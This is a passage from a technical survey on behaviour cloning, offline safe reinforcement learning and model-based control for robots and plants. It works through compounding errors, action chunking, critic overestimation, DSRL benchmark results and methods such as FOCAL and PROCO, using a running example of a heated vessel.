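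Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system of this type. During training, the clone's validation loss fell while its execution error rose. Random commands eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system is stable and random errors do not build up.

The proof does not rule out several approaches. An engineer who knows the dynamics can limit the search to policies that keep the system stable. A policy can also use its own history. For example, in the one-dimensional system x(next) = ±2x + u, where the sign is unknown, a policy that alternates between u = −2x and u = 2x brings x to zero within two steps, because one of the two commands always cancels the ±2x term. Random choices that depend on the state can also work, as can sharp jumps in the policy. *Diffusion policies*, which refine random numbers into an action, are a practical example of random policies, and they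 did better than plain cloning in the simulation.

If the system is unstable and has enough dimensions, the error can double at every step whatever the learning method or the form of the policy, and only different data can prevent this. This theorem does not cover the vessel, which has one dimension. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's states are spread widely enough.

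### Short action sequences and added noise

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that robotics teams already use. Action chunking changes how the policy acts, and exploratory data collection changes how the expert records the data.

In *action chunking*, the policy predicts a short sequence of actions from the current state, and the robot carries out several of them before the policy receives a new observation. This can help in a stable system, even though control engineers normally avoid reducing feedback. In such a system, errors grow harmfully because the clone reacts to its own errors. It does not react during a chunk, so the system's own stability damps the error. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the execution error is at most a constant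 times the error on the expert's states, however long the task. The chunks can be fairly short, since the required length grows only with the logarithm of the stability constants.

Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy commands a position for the gripper and a fast conventional control loop moves the arm there. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a difficult simulated task, "tool hang", with 50 or 100 demonstrations generated by a trained policy. Carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate. Predicting a long sequence but using only its first action did not bring the same benefit. The success rate fell again for very long chunks, the longest of which left the arm without feedback for about a second and a half. A robot working near people would also react late to anyone who stepped into its path during a chunk.

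On the vessel, chunking makes errors worse. If the first command of a ten-step chunk is off by 0.01, the error grows by 20% at each later step and reaches 0.05 before the policy reads the temperature again. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking also ruined performance in simulation with HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that has no stabilising low-level loops.

*Noise injection* is the remedy for such systems. While the expert demonstrates, a program adds small random disturbances to the commands sent to the machine, so the recordings show how the expert corrects them. With the vessel, disturbances of up to 0.2 can push the deviation as far as 0.4. If a linear clone's error is still at most 0.011 over that whole range, its slope must be within 0.03 of the expert's −0.7, so the clone, like the expert, roughly halves the deviation at each step.

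The recording program must save the command that the expert intended, without the added noise. In the HalfCheetah tests, training on the noisy commands gave very poor results. Some demonstrations should also be free of noise, because a policy can fit the noisy runs perfectly and still be wrong on the noise-free path. Zhang and colleagues prove that when half of the runs have added noise, the execution error grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. They assume that the expert stabilises the system and that the expert and the dynamics are both smooth, which is not always true of machines that make and break contact.

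The experiments used trained policies as experts on HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, with runs of up to 300 steps. On HalfCheetah, cloning with enough noise did about as well as DAgger and DART, an older method that adjusts the noise to the learner's errors over several rounds. On the humanoid, the two older methods sometimes did worse than cloning with simple noise. This suggests that an expert who is available only once may be enough. However, at the highest noise level, the humanoid expert fell often enough to lose about a fifth of the planned recording time. On a real humanoid, each of those falls could cause damage.

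An engineer can therefore choose based on how the machine behaves when it receives no feedback for a second. If it stays near its commanded position, the engineer can use chunking without collecting new data. If it falls over or drifts away, the data must include corrections, which can come from added noise, DAgger or demonstrations that start from bad states.

### Unsafe habits, wrong cues and averaged manoeuvres

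Even a policy that copies the expert perfectly, with no compounding error, will reproduce any unsafe habits in the recordings. If some of the recorded drivers run red lights, minimizing the loss trains the policy to copy those actions like any others.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, use a few labelled bad examples to correct this. Their method starts from a large set of recordings that all do the task well but with varying safety, and a small set that an engineer has marked as unsafe. Nobody has to assign a cost to individual steps. A network learns a cost between 0 and 1 for every state and action, so that the total cost C of an unsafe run tends to exceed that of a run from the mixed set. It does this by maximising

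exp(C of unsafe run) / (exp(C of unsafe run) + exp(C of mixed run))

A critic then estimates the future cost Q that follows each action, and the policy minimises

−log π(u | x) + α Q

The first term makes the recorded actions likely, as in ordinary cloning, and the second penalises actions that lead to costs. The weight α increases when the policy's actions have higher costs than the recorded ones.

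Burnwal and colleagues compared methods on six simulated tasks, three with speed limits and three with hazards to avoid. Plain cloning earned high rewards and high costs. Their method was nearly 2.8 times safer than the best competing method, and its costs were close to those of a method that had access to the true rewards and costs. On one task, they varied the number of unsafe examples from 50 down to 5. Safety gradually declined, because fewer examples cover fewer kinds of bad behaviour. The policy also limits only an average cost. (The next section covers the scores of plain cloning on safety benchmarks with recorded costs.)

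*A wrong cue* can fit the demonstrations as well as the right one. Suppose the vessel's clone receives both the temperature and its own previous command. The expert's rule halves the deviation at each step, so each command is half the previous one. A clone that ignores the temperature and halves its last command therefore matches every demonstration after the first step. A disturbance of 0.01 would then grow by 20% per step and pass 2.5 after 31 steps. Some researchers treat this as a separate problem of cause and effect. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that it is just a more visible form of distribution shift caused by feedback, which implies that the same remedies should help. With noise injection, for instance, the expert's next command also depends on the random disturbance, so the halving rule no longer fits.

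*Averaging two valid manoeuvres* can produce an invalid one. Imagine that half of the drivers steer around an obstacle to the left (u = −1) and half to the right (u = 1). The average squared loss is

½(u + 1)² + ½(u − 1)² = u² + 1

which is lowest at u = 0, straight into the obstacle. More demonstrations in the same proportions do not change this. A policy that can represent several separate options, such as a diffusion policy, can choose one side or the other. Simchowitz and colleagues note that this is the usual reason for using such policies, although their own results suggest that they also help when the expert has just one way of doing the task.

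### How many demonstrations a robot needs

The number of demonstrations needed depends on how precise the task is and what the policy has already learned. Kripner and Straka (2026) measured it in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* for a low-cost robot arm that moves a chess king between two named squares. The squares are 31 mm wide, and a grasp that is a few millimetres off topples the king. The policy was π0.5, a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. Its developers had already trained it on other robots. It predicts 50 actions at a time, and the arm carries out 10 of them, which takes about two-thirds of a second, before the policy processes new camera images.

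In a simulator, Kripner and Straka trained policies on demonstrations from a scripted expert that made human-like errors, then tested each policy on 1,000 attempts. The success rate was about 10% with 100 demonstrations, 32% with 1,000 and 60% with 10,000, and further training raised the last figure to 64%. They trained each policy only once, so small differences mean little, but success clearly rose with more demonstrations.

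On the real arm, one person recorded 259 successful moves, which amounted to about half an hour of motion. Some policies learned from these alone, and others had first practised on 10,000 simulated demonstrations. Each made 25 attempts:

| Real demonstrations | Successes with simulated practice | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7 | 0 |
| 128 | 18 | 2 |
| 256 | 14 to 17 | 5 to 10 |

The ranges come from different lengths of training. With so few attempts, the drop from 18 to 17 or fewer could be chance, but the difference between 18 and 2 is very unlikely to be. Simulated practice removed the need for a large share of the real demonstrations, even though the simulated policy failed more than a third of the time.

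The study also found that error on the expert's states predicts success poorly. After about 79,000 training updates, policies trained on the five dataset sizes all had an average action error of 22 to 24 mm, but their success rates ranged from 8% to 48%. One likely reason is that the error is averaged over the whole movement, while a difference of a few millimetres during the grasp determines whether the king falls over.

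The validation loss was misleading. With 100 demonstrations, it was lowest after about 2,000 updates, when the policy never succeeded, and then more than doubled while the success rate rose to 10%. The standard advice to stop training at the lowest validation loss would therefore have selected a useless policy. Even test runs can mislead if they are done at the wrong point in training. One policy succeeded in 29% of attempts before a final phase in which the size of the updates shrank to zero, and in 60% after it.

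### Demonstrations of recovery

Skilled experts rarely drop things, so their recordings seldom show how to recover when something is dropped. *Physical AI* points out that a failure may leave a robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue. A policy cloned only from successful grasps may continue to the tray with an empty gripper.

In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether demonstrations of recovery help. They first trained a policy on ordinary demonstrations of two tasks for a real arm, stacking two blocks and placing a block in a basket. They then trained two copies of the policy further, with equal amounts of additional data. One copy received more ordinary demonstrations. The other received demonstrations in which an operator started from the original policy's failures, such as missed grasps and dropped blocks, and completed the task. This resembles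 DAgger in that the data come from states the learner reached, but the operator finishes the task instead of labelling each state.

The policy trained on corrections succeeded in about 86 of 100 attempts, 50 on each task, compared with about 79 for the comparison policy. This is a gain of 7.0 percentage points, or 8.9% in relative terms. The success rate improved on both tasks, but a difference of this size could still be chance.

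A second experiment used failures only to decide which existing demonstrations to train on. The program identified the kinds of movement that most often went wrong and selected matching pieces of successful demonstrations. Training on these pieces raised the average success rate over five simulated tasks from 38.0% to 46.2%, compared with 39.6% for randomly selected pieces. Success was higher than with random selection on four tasks and 7 percentage points lower on the fifth.

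Corrections helped less in Kripner and Straka's chess simulator, where an automatic coach took over whenever the policy was about to fail, grasped or placed the king properly, and then handed back control. Training on about 1,000 of these runs brought no consistent gain over ordinary cloning. Adding the policy's own successful runs to the training data did not measurably help either. There are good theoretical reasons to record recoveries, but these experiments do not yet show a large or dependable benefit on robot arms.

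## Training from operating logs: offline reinforcement learning

A demonstration shows what an expert did, and a cloned policy copies it whether or not it worked well. The operating log of a plant or vehicle usually also records the results, such as the energy used or the alarms that followed. Offline reinforcement learning uses these results to favour better actions, and it can combine good actions from different runs. If one operator starts batches well but finishes them badly, and another does the reverse, the learned policy can take the start from the first and the finish from the second. Most methods train a critic to estimate how good each action is, and many of their failures begin with errors in that critic.

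### Why a critic goes wrong on a log

Each entry in the log holds a state x, an action u, a reward r and the next state. The *Bellman update* turns every entry into a target,

target = r + γ × (the highest Q(x(next), u′) over all actions u′)

and moves the critic's estimate Q(x, u) towards it. The second term assumes that the controller will choose the best action from the next step on. As the program repeats the update, information about later rewards spreads back to earlier states.

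The update can go wrong because it takes the highest estimated value among all possible actions, while the log shows the results of only one or a few in any one state. The network has to extrapolate the values of the rest. Suppose the vessel's operators always cooled when the temperature deviation reached 2, so no log entry shows what heating does there. If the network happens to give full heating the highest value, the policy will heat. The deviation then jumps to 1.2 × 2 + 0.5 = 2.9, which exceeds 2.5, the largest deviation from which the vessel can still be saved. A learner practising in a simulator would try this once, receive a poor reward and correct its estimate, but an offline learner cannot try it.

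The estimates do not even have to be wrong on average. Take ten unseen actions that are all equally good, and give each estimate an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is the one with the largest error, and the largest of ten such errors is 1.54 on average. The next update builds this into the target. If the estimates are already too high by b, they become too high by

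b(next) = γ × (b + 1.54)

With γ = 0.99, the bias is 1.5 after one round of updates, 15 after ten and 97 after a hundred. It levels off at 0.99 × 1.54 / 0.01, or about 152. If the reward is at most 1 per step, the highest possible return is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bias alone eventually exceeds it. This gives engineers a simple test, because any critic estimate above the highest possible return must be wrong.

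This calculation assumes new errors in every round and no data to correct them. In practice, similar actions have similar errors and the logged data constrain some estimates, so the bias may well be smaller. Many programs also train two critics and use the lower estimate, which reduces the bias further.

### Three remedies and what they give up

*TD3+BC*, which Fujimoto and Gu introduced in 2021, keeps the policy close to the logged actions. For every logged pair of x and u, the policy π minimises

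(π(x) − u)² − λ Q(x, π(x))

The first term is ordinary behaviour cloning, and the second rewards actions that the critic rates highly. The program divides λ by the average size of Q, so the balance does not depend on the units of the reward. For an objective of this kind, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, work out how far the best action lies from the logged one:

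π(x) = u + (λ/2) × (slope of Q with respect to the action)

With λ = 0.1 and a slope of 2, the policy's action differs from the logged action by 0.1. This keeps the policy away from distant actions with absurdly high estimates, but also from distant actions that really are better. The policy also copies poor logged actions as strongly as good ones. Where operators passed an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the squared distance again pulls a simple policy towards the middle.

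*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), published by Kumar and colleagues in 2020, changes the critic instead. It minimises

(Q(x, u) − target)² + α × [ log(sum of exp Q(x, u′) over all actions u′) − Q(x, u) ]

The added term lowers the estimates of all actions, especially the highest, and raises that of the logged action. Suppose the logged action has an estimate of 5 and an unseen one has 8. The unseen action then receives e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁵), or 95%, of the downward push. Training on the data keeps the logged action's estimate near its target, but there are no data to counteract the push on the unseen action. The estimate for a good action that no operator tried therefore falls in the same way as the estimate for a bad one. If α is too large, the policy does little more than copy the log, and if it is too small, the overestimates remain. The added term also makes the critic's estimates unreliable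 as forecasts of the return.

*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL), by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, never asks the critic about an unseen action. It trains a second network V(x) on the logged actions. With d = Q(x, u) − V(x), the loss is

ω d² if d is positive, and (1 − ω) d² if d is negative

This is the *expectile loss*. With ω = 0.5, V is the average value of the logged actions, and a higher ω moves V towards the value of the best one. If a state has two equally common actions worth 0 and 10, V is 5 for ω = 0.5, 7 for ω = 0.7 and 9 for ω = 0.9. The critic's target becomes r + γ V(x(next)), which requires no search for the action with the highest estimate. However, IQL misses any action better than the best one in the log, and a very high ω makes V depend on only a few log entries.

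IQL usually produces its policy by cloning the logged actions, weighting each by exp((Q − V)/τ), where τ controls how strongly the weights favor better actions. If the critic overestimates Q − V by 3τ, the weight is multiplied by e³, or about 20, so a few log entries can dominate the training. Keswani and colleagues prove that the variance of these updates grows exponentially with the critic's error. Programs therefore cap the weights, but then all actions that reach the cap get the same weight, even if some are better than others.

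None of these remedies makes the policy safe. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, prove a bound for policies that stay close to the logged behaviour:

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the logged behaviour + (c_max + γa) × √(2ε) / (1 − γ)²

Here c_max is the highest cost of one step, ε limits how much the two sets of action probabilities differ, and a compares the cost of the logged actions with that of the policy's own. With c_max = 1, a = 0 and γ = 0.99, the bound keeps the extra cost below 1 only if ε is at most 0.000000005. Such a policy would be practically a copy of the operators, including any habit of exceeding the limits. The exponential growth of errors that Simchowitz and colleagues proved for imitation also applies to offline reinforcement learning. (Offline methods that learn a model of the dynamics belong to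 the next section.)

### Two kinds of safety critic

For a limit on the average cost, the engineer trains another critic on the recorded costs. The usual tool for staying within the budget κ is a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which puts a price on cost. The program replaces each reward with

r − λ × (c − (1 − γ)κ)

where (1 − γ)κ is one step's share of the budget. It raises λ when the policy costs too much and lowers it when there is room to spare. On a real machine or in a simulator, the program could count the violations. With only a log, it has to estimate them, and the dangerous errors now point the other way. A policy that searches for cheap actions finds those whose cost the critic underestimates. By the same arithmetic as before, the cheapest-looking of ten unseen actions seems 1.54 too cheap.

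*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids a separate cost estimate in every round. Its method uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm to choose among five fixed values of λ between 0 and 5, and trains the policy for ten steps with TD3+BC between choices. The theory covers an average over all the policies from training, but the practical version keeps only the last one.

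A different kind of critic estimates the worst future violation. FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues, sets

h(x) = −1 if the state is within its limits, and 25 if it is not

The critic Q_h(x, u) estimates the highest h from now on if the controller takes action u and then acts as safely as possible. V_h(x) is the lowest Q_h among the actions. A state belongs to the recoverable set if V_h(x) is zero or less. The target for each log entry is

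target = (1 − γ) h(x) + γ × (the larger of h(x) and V_h(x(next)))

When the vessel's deviation is 3, h is −1 because nothing has broken yet, but damage follows at the ninth step even with full cooling. A state n steps before an unavoidable violation has the value 26γⁿ − 1. For n = 9 and γ = 0.99 this is 22.8, well above zero, so the critic would classify the state as one from which damage cannot be avoided.

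By the same formula, the value falls below zero when n exceeds 324, so the critic treats a violation that is certain to occur that far ahead as no violation. This would not matter for the vessel, but it could for slow wear. Once a state is lost, the policy can lower the value only by postponing the violation, not by making it shorter or milder.

Random outcomes are a bigger problem, because the squared loss averages over the next states in the log. Suppose an action usually leads to a perfectly safe state but sometimes to one with a value of 22.8. The critic still rates the action as safe if the bad outcome occurs less than about 4% of the time. An average-cost critic has a similar tolerance, but the engineer sets it explicitly through the budget.

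To search all actions for the safest one, FOCAL would have to evaluate actions that are not in the logs, so it estimates V_h from the safer logged actions in each state, using an expectile loss that favours low values. If the operators never tried the action that would have saved the system, the critic may label a recoverable state as unrecoverable.

### The DSRL benchmark

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, the set of logs on which most of these methods are compared. It covers 38 simulated tasks: 21 from Safety-Gymnasium, where robots avoid hazards or keep to speed limits; 8 shorter ones from Bullet-Safety-Gym; and 9 driving tasks from MetaDrive. To produce the logs, Liu and colleagues trained policies with several safe-learning algorithms under different cost limits, then removed runs that were too similar.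 More than 75,000 runs remain, with widely varying rewards and costs.

A normalised reward of 0 corresponds to the lowest return in the data and 1 to the highest. The normalised cost is the average cost of a run divided by the limit, and a policy passes if it is at most 1. Liu and colleagues averaged the normalised cost over three cost limits, three training runs and 20 test episodes for each. Averaging over limits can hide a failure at one of them. For example, normalised costs of 0.2, 0.3 and 2.2 average 0.9, which counts as a pass.

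Cloning the whole log passed only 7 of the 38 tasks. Cloning only the runs that had met the limit passed 31, but the reward fell from 0.46 to 0.34 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and from 0.42 to 0.18 in driving. This simple baseline was safer than the methods with cost critics. BCQ-Lag had an average cost of about three times the limit on Safety-Gymnasium. CPQ's average cost was almost three times the limit there but almost zero in driving, where its reward was lower than that of the worst run in the data. Liu and colleagues attribute these swings to the cost critic. A small bias rarely matters when only the reward counts, but near a limit, underestimating the cost removes the penalty and overestimating it makes the policy too cautious.

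Some later methods don't use a critic. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to predict actions from the recent history, the return still wanted and the cost budget still left. They first discard all runs above the cost limit, then add each run's unused budget to its budget labels. For example, with a limit of 10, a run with a total cost of 4 starts with a label of 10 instead of 4. Every training run therefore starts with a budget label equal to the limit, which is also the starting budget the network receives in use. The method passed 35 of the 38 tasks.

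### FOCAL and its rivals

FOCAL dates from November 2026 and combines several of these ideas:

1. IQL trains the reward critic, and the program trains the worst-violation critic separately.
2. A generative network learns to turn a state and some random numbers into an action like those in the log. Like a diffusion policy, it can represent several separate manoeuvres.
3. In states that look recoverable, training moves the network's actions towards higher reward. In states that look lost, it moves them towards a smaller violation. A term like the one in TD3+BC keeps them near the logged actions in both cases.
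4. Training skips entries where an unsafe action was taken from a recoverable state, as well as entries where the safety estimates contradict each other.
5. In use, the network proposes 16 actions. The program drops those that the violation critic rates as unsafe and carries out the one with the highest expected reward. If none is left, it takes the least hazardous.

Near the edge of the recoverable set, the program also draws the random numbers from a narrower range to keep the proposals closer to typical logged actions. On a task where a car drives to a goal past hazards, this lowered the normalised cost to 0.80, while every fixed range that Keswani and colleagues tried gave at least 1.36.

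They compared FOCAL with seven other methods on 26 of the DSRL tasks, with limits of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the others. The last three columns give the average normalised reward and cost:

| Method | Approach | Tasks passed | Safety-Gymnasium (9) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | MetaDrive (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | copies the whole log | 0 | 0.49 / 7.67 | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.40 / 3.21 |
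| BCQ-Lag | stays near the log, with a price on cost | 1 | 0.52 / 12.58 | 0.71 / 10.63 | 0.59 / 7.48 |
| COptiDICE | reweights the log to meet the limit | 2 | 0.32 / 6.96 | 0.55 / 7.64 | 0.63 / 10.26 |
| CDT | predicts actions from the wanted return and cost | 10 | 0.61 / 3.65 | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.25 / 1.45 |
| CPQ | treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe | 12 | 0.05 / 11.51 | 0.32 / 5.28 | −0.06 / 0.24 |
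| LSPC | generative network with weighted cloning | 15 | 0.49 / 1.29 | 0.43 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 1.22 |
| FISOR | worst-violation critic with a diffusion policy | 26 | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 |
| FOCAL | the steps above | 26 | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

Only FOCAL and FISOR, the two methods with a worst-violation critic, passed on every task. FOCAL earned a higher reward than FISOR on 16 tasks, but in driving its average reward was about the same and its safety cost was almost three times as high. FOCAL was also faster, taking 1.4 seconds to run a thousand steps of a simulated walker, including the simulation, while FISOR took about 18 because it refines each action over several rounds. When Keswani and colleagues replaced FOCAL's training objective with weighted cloning, the safety cost fluctuated more and exceeded the limit several times during training.

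The cloning baseline in this table is weak because it also copies the unsafe runs. The original benchmark's clone, trained only on safe runs, would have been a fairer comparison, although it also does poorly under tight limits. When Chemingui and colleagues tested it on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a limit of 5, it passed on one, compared with six under the looser limits that Liu and colleagues used.

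### What a pass does and does not rule out

A method passes in DSRL if its average cost stays within a limit, which is the weakest of the three meanings of safe. On one driving task with moderate traffic, FOCAL passed with a normalised cost of 0.94, or an average cost of 4.7 per drive. Costs in that task come from hitting other vehicles and leaving the road.

The average also covers three separately trained policies, but an engineer would install only one. On a task where a car has to avoid hazards, FOCAL's normalised cost, where 1 is the limit, was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 across the three. Because costs cannot be negative, one policy must have cost about 1.9 times the limit and the other two almost nothing. Chemingui and colleagues report that their method met the limit on all eight of their tasks, but on one task the cost was 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18, so one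 policy must have cost twice the limit.

Results also differ between studies. FISOR passed on the BallRun and DroneRun tasks in the FOCAL comparison, with costs of 0.00 and 0.55. It failed on both in tests by Chemingui and colleagues that used the same limit of 5, with costs of 1.28 and 2.52.

Twenty episodes are too few to estimate the rate of rare accidents reliably. If a policy completes all 20 without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 14% of episodes (at 95% confidence). For example, FOCAL's main comparison reports a cost of 0.00 for a car driving in circles, but a separate test of the critic on the same task recorded violations.

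That separate test measured how often the violation critic was wrong about the actions that FOCAL carried out. On the three tasks with violations, the critic had rated the action as safe in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that were followed by a violation later in the episode. Across all five tasks, it rated 9% to 32% of the harmless steps as unsafe. Some of the violations it missed may have come from later mistakes by the policy instead of an error at the step it rated as safe. Even so, Keswani and colleagues conclude that FOCAL gives no guarantee for individual states.

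### Logs without recorded violations

Good operators avoid violations, so a well-run plant's log may contain none. FOCAL can cope with fewer violations. On three tasks, Keswani and colleagues trained it on only the 20% of runs with the lowest cost. It still had no measurable cost in the tests, but its reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on one task and from 0.83 to 0.27 on another. The training runs still had average costs of 10 to 19, so the critic had plenty of violations to learn from.

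If the log contains no violations, h is −1 in every entry and the critic learns to rate every state as safe. Suppose the vessel's operators shut it down whenever the deviation reaches 3. The log then contains many states between 2.5 and 3, none followed by damage, and the critic counts them as recoverable. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, give the example of an operator who stops a robot just before it hits an obstacle. The last recorded state is safe, but without the operator the robot's momentum would have caused a collision.

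Their method, PROCO, published in May 2026, generates the missing violations:

1. Several networks learn to predict the next state from the log.
2. A large language model reads a written description of the task and its safety limit, and writes a cost function that is stricter than the limit. This places the artificial violations closer to the recorded states, so the predictions do not have to reach as far ahead.
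3. The program tests the cost function on up to 100 known unsafe samples, all of which it must flag. It must also flag a share of the log within a preset range. If it fails, the language model receives the results and tries again.
4. From recorded states, the program simulates a few steps of the current policy with some random noise, and keeps the simulated runs that end in a violation.
5. The violation critic trains on the log and these runs together, using the most pessimistic of the predicted next states. The reward critic and the policy train only on the real log.

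Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks after removing all unsafe samples from the logs. Adding PROCO to FISOR raised the number of tasks it passed from 0 to 15 and cut its average cost from 10.7 times the limit to 0.6 times. Two other methods went from 2 passes to 8 and from 1 to 12. Plain cloning passed none, even though it had no unsafe samples to copy. Liu and colleagues' safe clone did better partly because they removed every run that had exceeded the limit, while Xue and colleagues kept states that lead to a violation.

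PROCO made FISOR safer but cut its average reward from 0.50 to 0.14. On several tasks the reward was close to zero, so some policies may be safe mainly because they achieve little. The method also needs a good model. On navigation tasks, where the dynamics were harder to predict, longer simulated runs reduced safety. When Xue and colleagues put all the unsafe data back into the log, PROCO still made FISOR safer but lowered its reward, so an engineer with many recorded violations has less reason to use it.

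PROCO can only generate violations of limits that someone has described. A plant with no recorded accidents does not have the 100 unsafe samples used to check the cost function, so engineers might take them from a simulator or write them by hand.

### Other gaps in the log

*Operators may act on information that the log does not store.* Suppose half of the vessel's batches are reactive, which the operators can tell from the delivery note. They cool reactive batches hard, and 20% of these still overheat, compared with the 60% that would overheat with gentle cooling. They cool the other batches gently, and 5% overheat. The log omits the delivery note, so it shows only that batches cooled hard overheat four times as often as batches cooled gently. A critic trained on this log will score gentle cooling higher for every batch. If those scores determine the cooling, the overall rate of overheating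 will rise from 12.5% to 32.5%.

TD3+BC, CQL and IQL do not prevent this, because both actions are common in the log. A warning sign is that operators acted very differently in states that look the same. The engineer can then ask them why and add the missing measurement to the log. The engineer can also run a short trial, choosing between permitted actions at random so that the hidden cause no longer affects which action is taken. DSRL scores cannot reveal this fault, because the policies that produced DSRL's logs acted on the same observations that the logs store.

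*Routine operation covers few actions.* If a conventional controller always used u = −0.7x, the log contains only one action for each state. Adding any multiple of (u + 0.7x) to the critic leaves its fit unchanged, since this expression is zero in every entry. The critic's slope with respect to the action is therefore arbitrary, and TD3+BC may adjust the action in either direction. IQL becomes behaviour cloning because the log has no alternative actions to compare. More months of the same operation would not help, but small planned changes to the setpoints would, provided the vessel stays well inside its recoverable set.

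A log can also cover many actions and still be lopsided. Liu and colleagues removed the high-reward runs from the low-cost half of their data, leaving the highest rewards only in high-cost runs. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, the resulting policies usually had higher rewards and higher costs. When they instead removed high-reward runs from the high-cost half, the policies tended to be safer. In another test, they relabelled up to 10% of the high-cost runs as low-cost and high-reward, an error that a faulty sensor might cause. Several methods performed worse, and CPQ's performance fell drastically on Safety-Gymnasium.

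*Equipment ages after the log ends.* Suppose deposits in the vessel's cooling pipes reduce the strongest cooling command from 0.5 to 0.4. Cooling can then offset the 20% growth only up to a deviation of 2, so the recoverable set shrinks. A critic trained on the old log still rates a deviation of 2.2 as safe, but even with full cooling it now rises to 2.24 at the next step and passes 5 at the fifteenth. DSRL cannot test for this either, because its tests run on the same simulator that produced each log.

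Ageing is easier to detect than a hidden cause because it changes which state follows a given state and action. Full cooling used to lower a deviation of 2.2 to 2.14, but now the deviation rises even with full cooling. An engineer can fit a simple model to the oldest entries to predict the next state, then check whether its errors grow on the newest ones. If they do, the old entries no longer describe the machine, and the critic needs newer data before anyone relies on its estimate of what is safe.

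## Training with a learned model of the system

In model-based reinforcement learning, a learned model predicts the machine's next state, so possible actions can be compared before the machine carries out any of them. This can save many real trials, but it also risks model exploitation, which means choosing actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

### From recorded steps to actions

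Most methods follow the same procedure:

1. The machine runs under an operator, an older controller or random commands, and a program records each transition: the state x, the action u, the reward r and the next state.
2. A network f̂ learns to predict the next state by minimising

loss = (1/N) × the sum over all transitions of ‖f̂(x, u) − x(next)‖²

Many programs train an *ensemble*, a handful of such networks with different random starting weights. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where data is plentiful and to differ elsewhere.

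3. The program either plans with the model or trains a policy on its predictions.
4. The machine runs with the result, the program adds the new transitions to the data, and the procedure repeats from step 2. Offline methods stop after step 3.

*Planning* happens while the machine runs. At each moment, the planner generates possible sequences of actions, predicts where each one leads and adds up the predicted rewards, often including a critic's estimate of the rewards after the last step. The machine carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then the planner measures the new state and starts again. Control engineers call this model predictive control.

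The computation needed to plan each decision varies widely. PlaNet, a 2019 planner that works from camera images, makes 120,000 predictions per decision because it evaluates 1,000 sequences of 12 actions in each of ten rounds. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) uses a trained policy to propose five sequences, then adjusts each one in the direction that raises its predicted return, which takes 75 predictions. Despite making fewer predictions, Dream-MPC took longer per decision on the same graphics card, at 45 milliseconds compared with PlaNet's 31, partly because the software library could not yet run one of its operations in parallel.

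A policy can be trained on the model's predictions before it controls the real system. MBPO, the standard procedure, starts from recorded states, lets the current policy act in the model for a few steps, and trains the policy and critic on these predicted transitions together with the real ones. Dreamer does something similar for camera images by compressing each image into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicting how those numbers change. The finished policy can run without the model.

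### How many real trials a model saves

A model fitted to data from a real run can predict the outcomes of many action sequences besides the one that was carried out. Because the system's dynamics do not depend on the goal, the same recordings can be used for several tasks.

The early evidence came from simulated robots. PETS, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, plans with an ensemble of learned models. On HalfCheetah, it matched soft actor-critic (SAC), a common model-free method, with an eighth as many steps, and PPO with less than a hundredth as many. A year later, Janner and colleagues reported that MBPO did as well on a simulated four-legged robot after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. Spieler and Behnke compared Dreamer, introduced in 2020, with a version of SAC for camera images on four simulated tasks. Dreamer scored higher on all four, but PlaNet, which also learns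 a model, scored lower than SAC on two, so a learned model does not guarantee an advantage.

Robots can also learn quickly on hardware without a world model. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) cites DayDreamer, in which real robots learned walking, manipulation and navigation with a world model, and also cites a four-legged robot that learned to walk forward in 20 minutes without one.

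A more recent measurement comes from Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSample*. Their starting point was HIL-SERL, the method that combines demonstrations, practice and human intervention. While a real arm practises, a video model takes short pieces of its runs, changes the actions slightly and predicts the new camera images. A second network judges whether each predicted attempt succeeded. The critic then trains on real and predicted attempts together, with less weight on the predicted ones while the policy's choice of actions is still very random. Both methods began with 20 demonstrations per task:

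| Task | Success with HIL-SERL | Success with WorldSample | Minutes with HIL-SERL | Minutes with WorldSample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 84% | 95% | 30 | 24 |
| Insertion | 63% | 95% | 60 | 30 |
| Sorting | 66% | 95% | 75 | 50 |
| Pick and place | 55% | 84% | 110 | 100 |
| Assembly | 10% | 42% | 140 | 120 |

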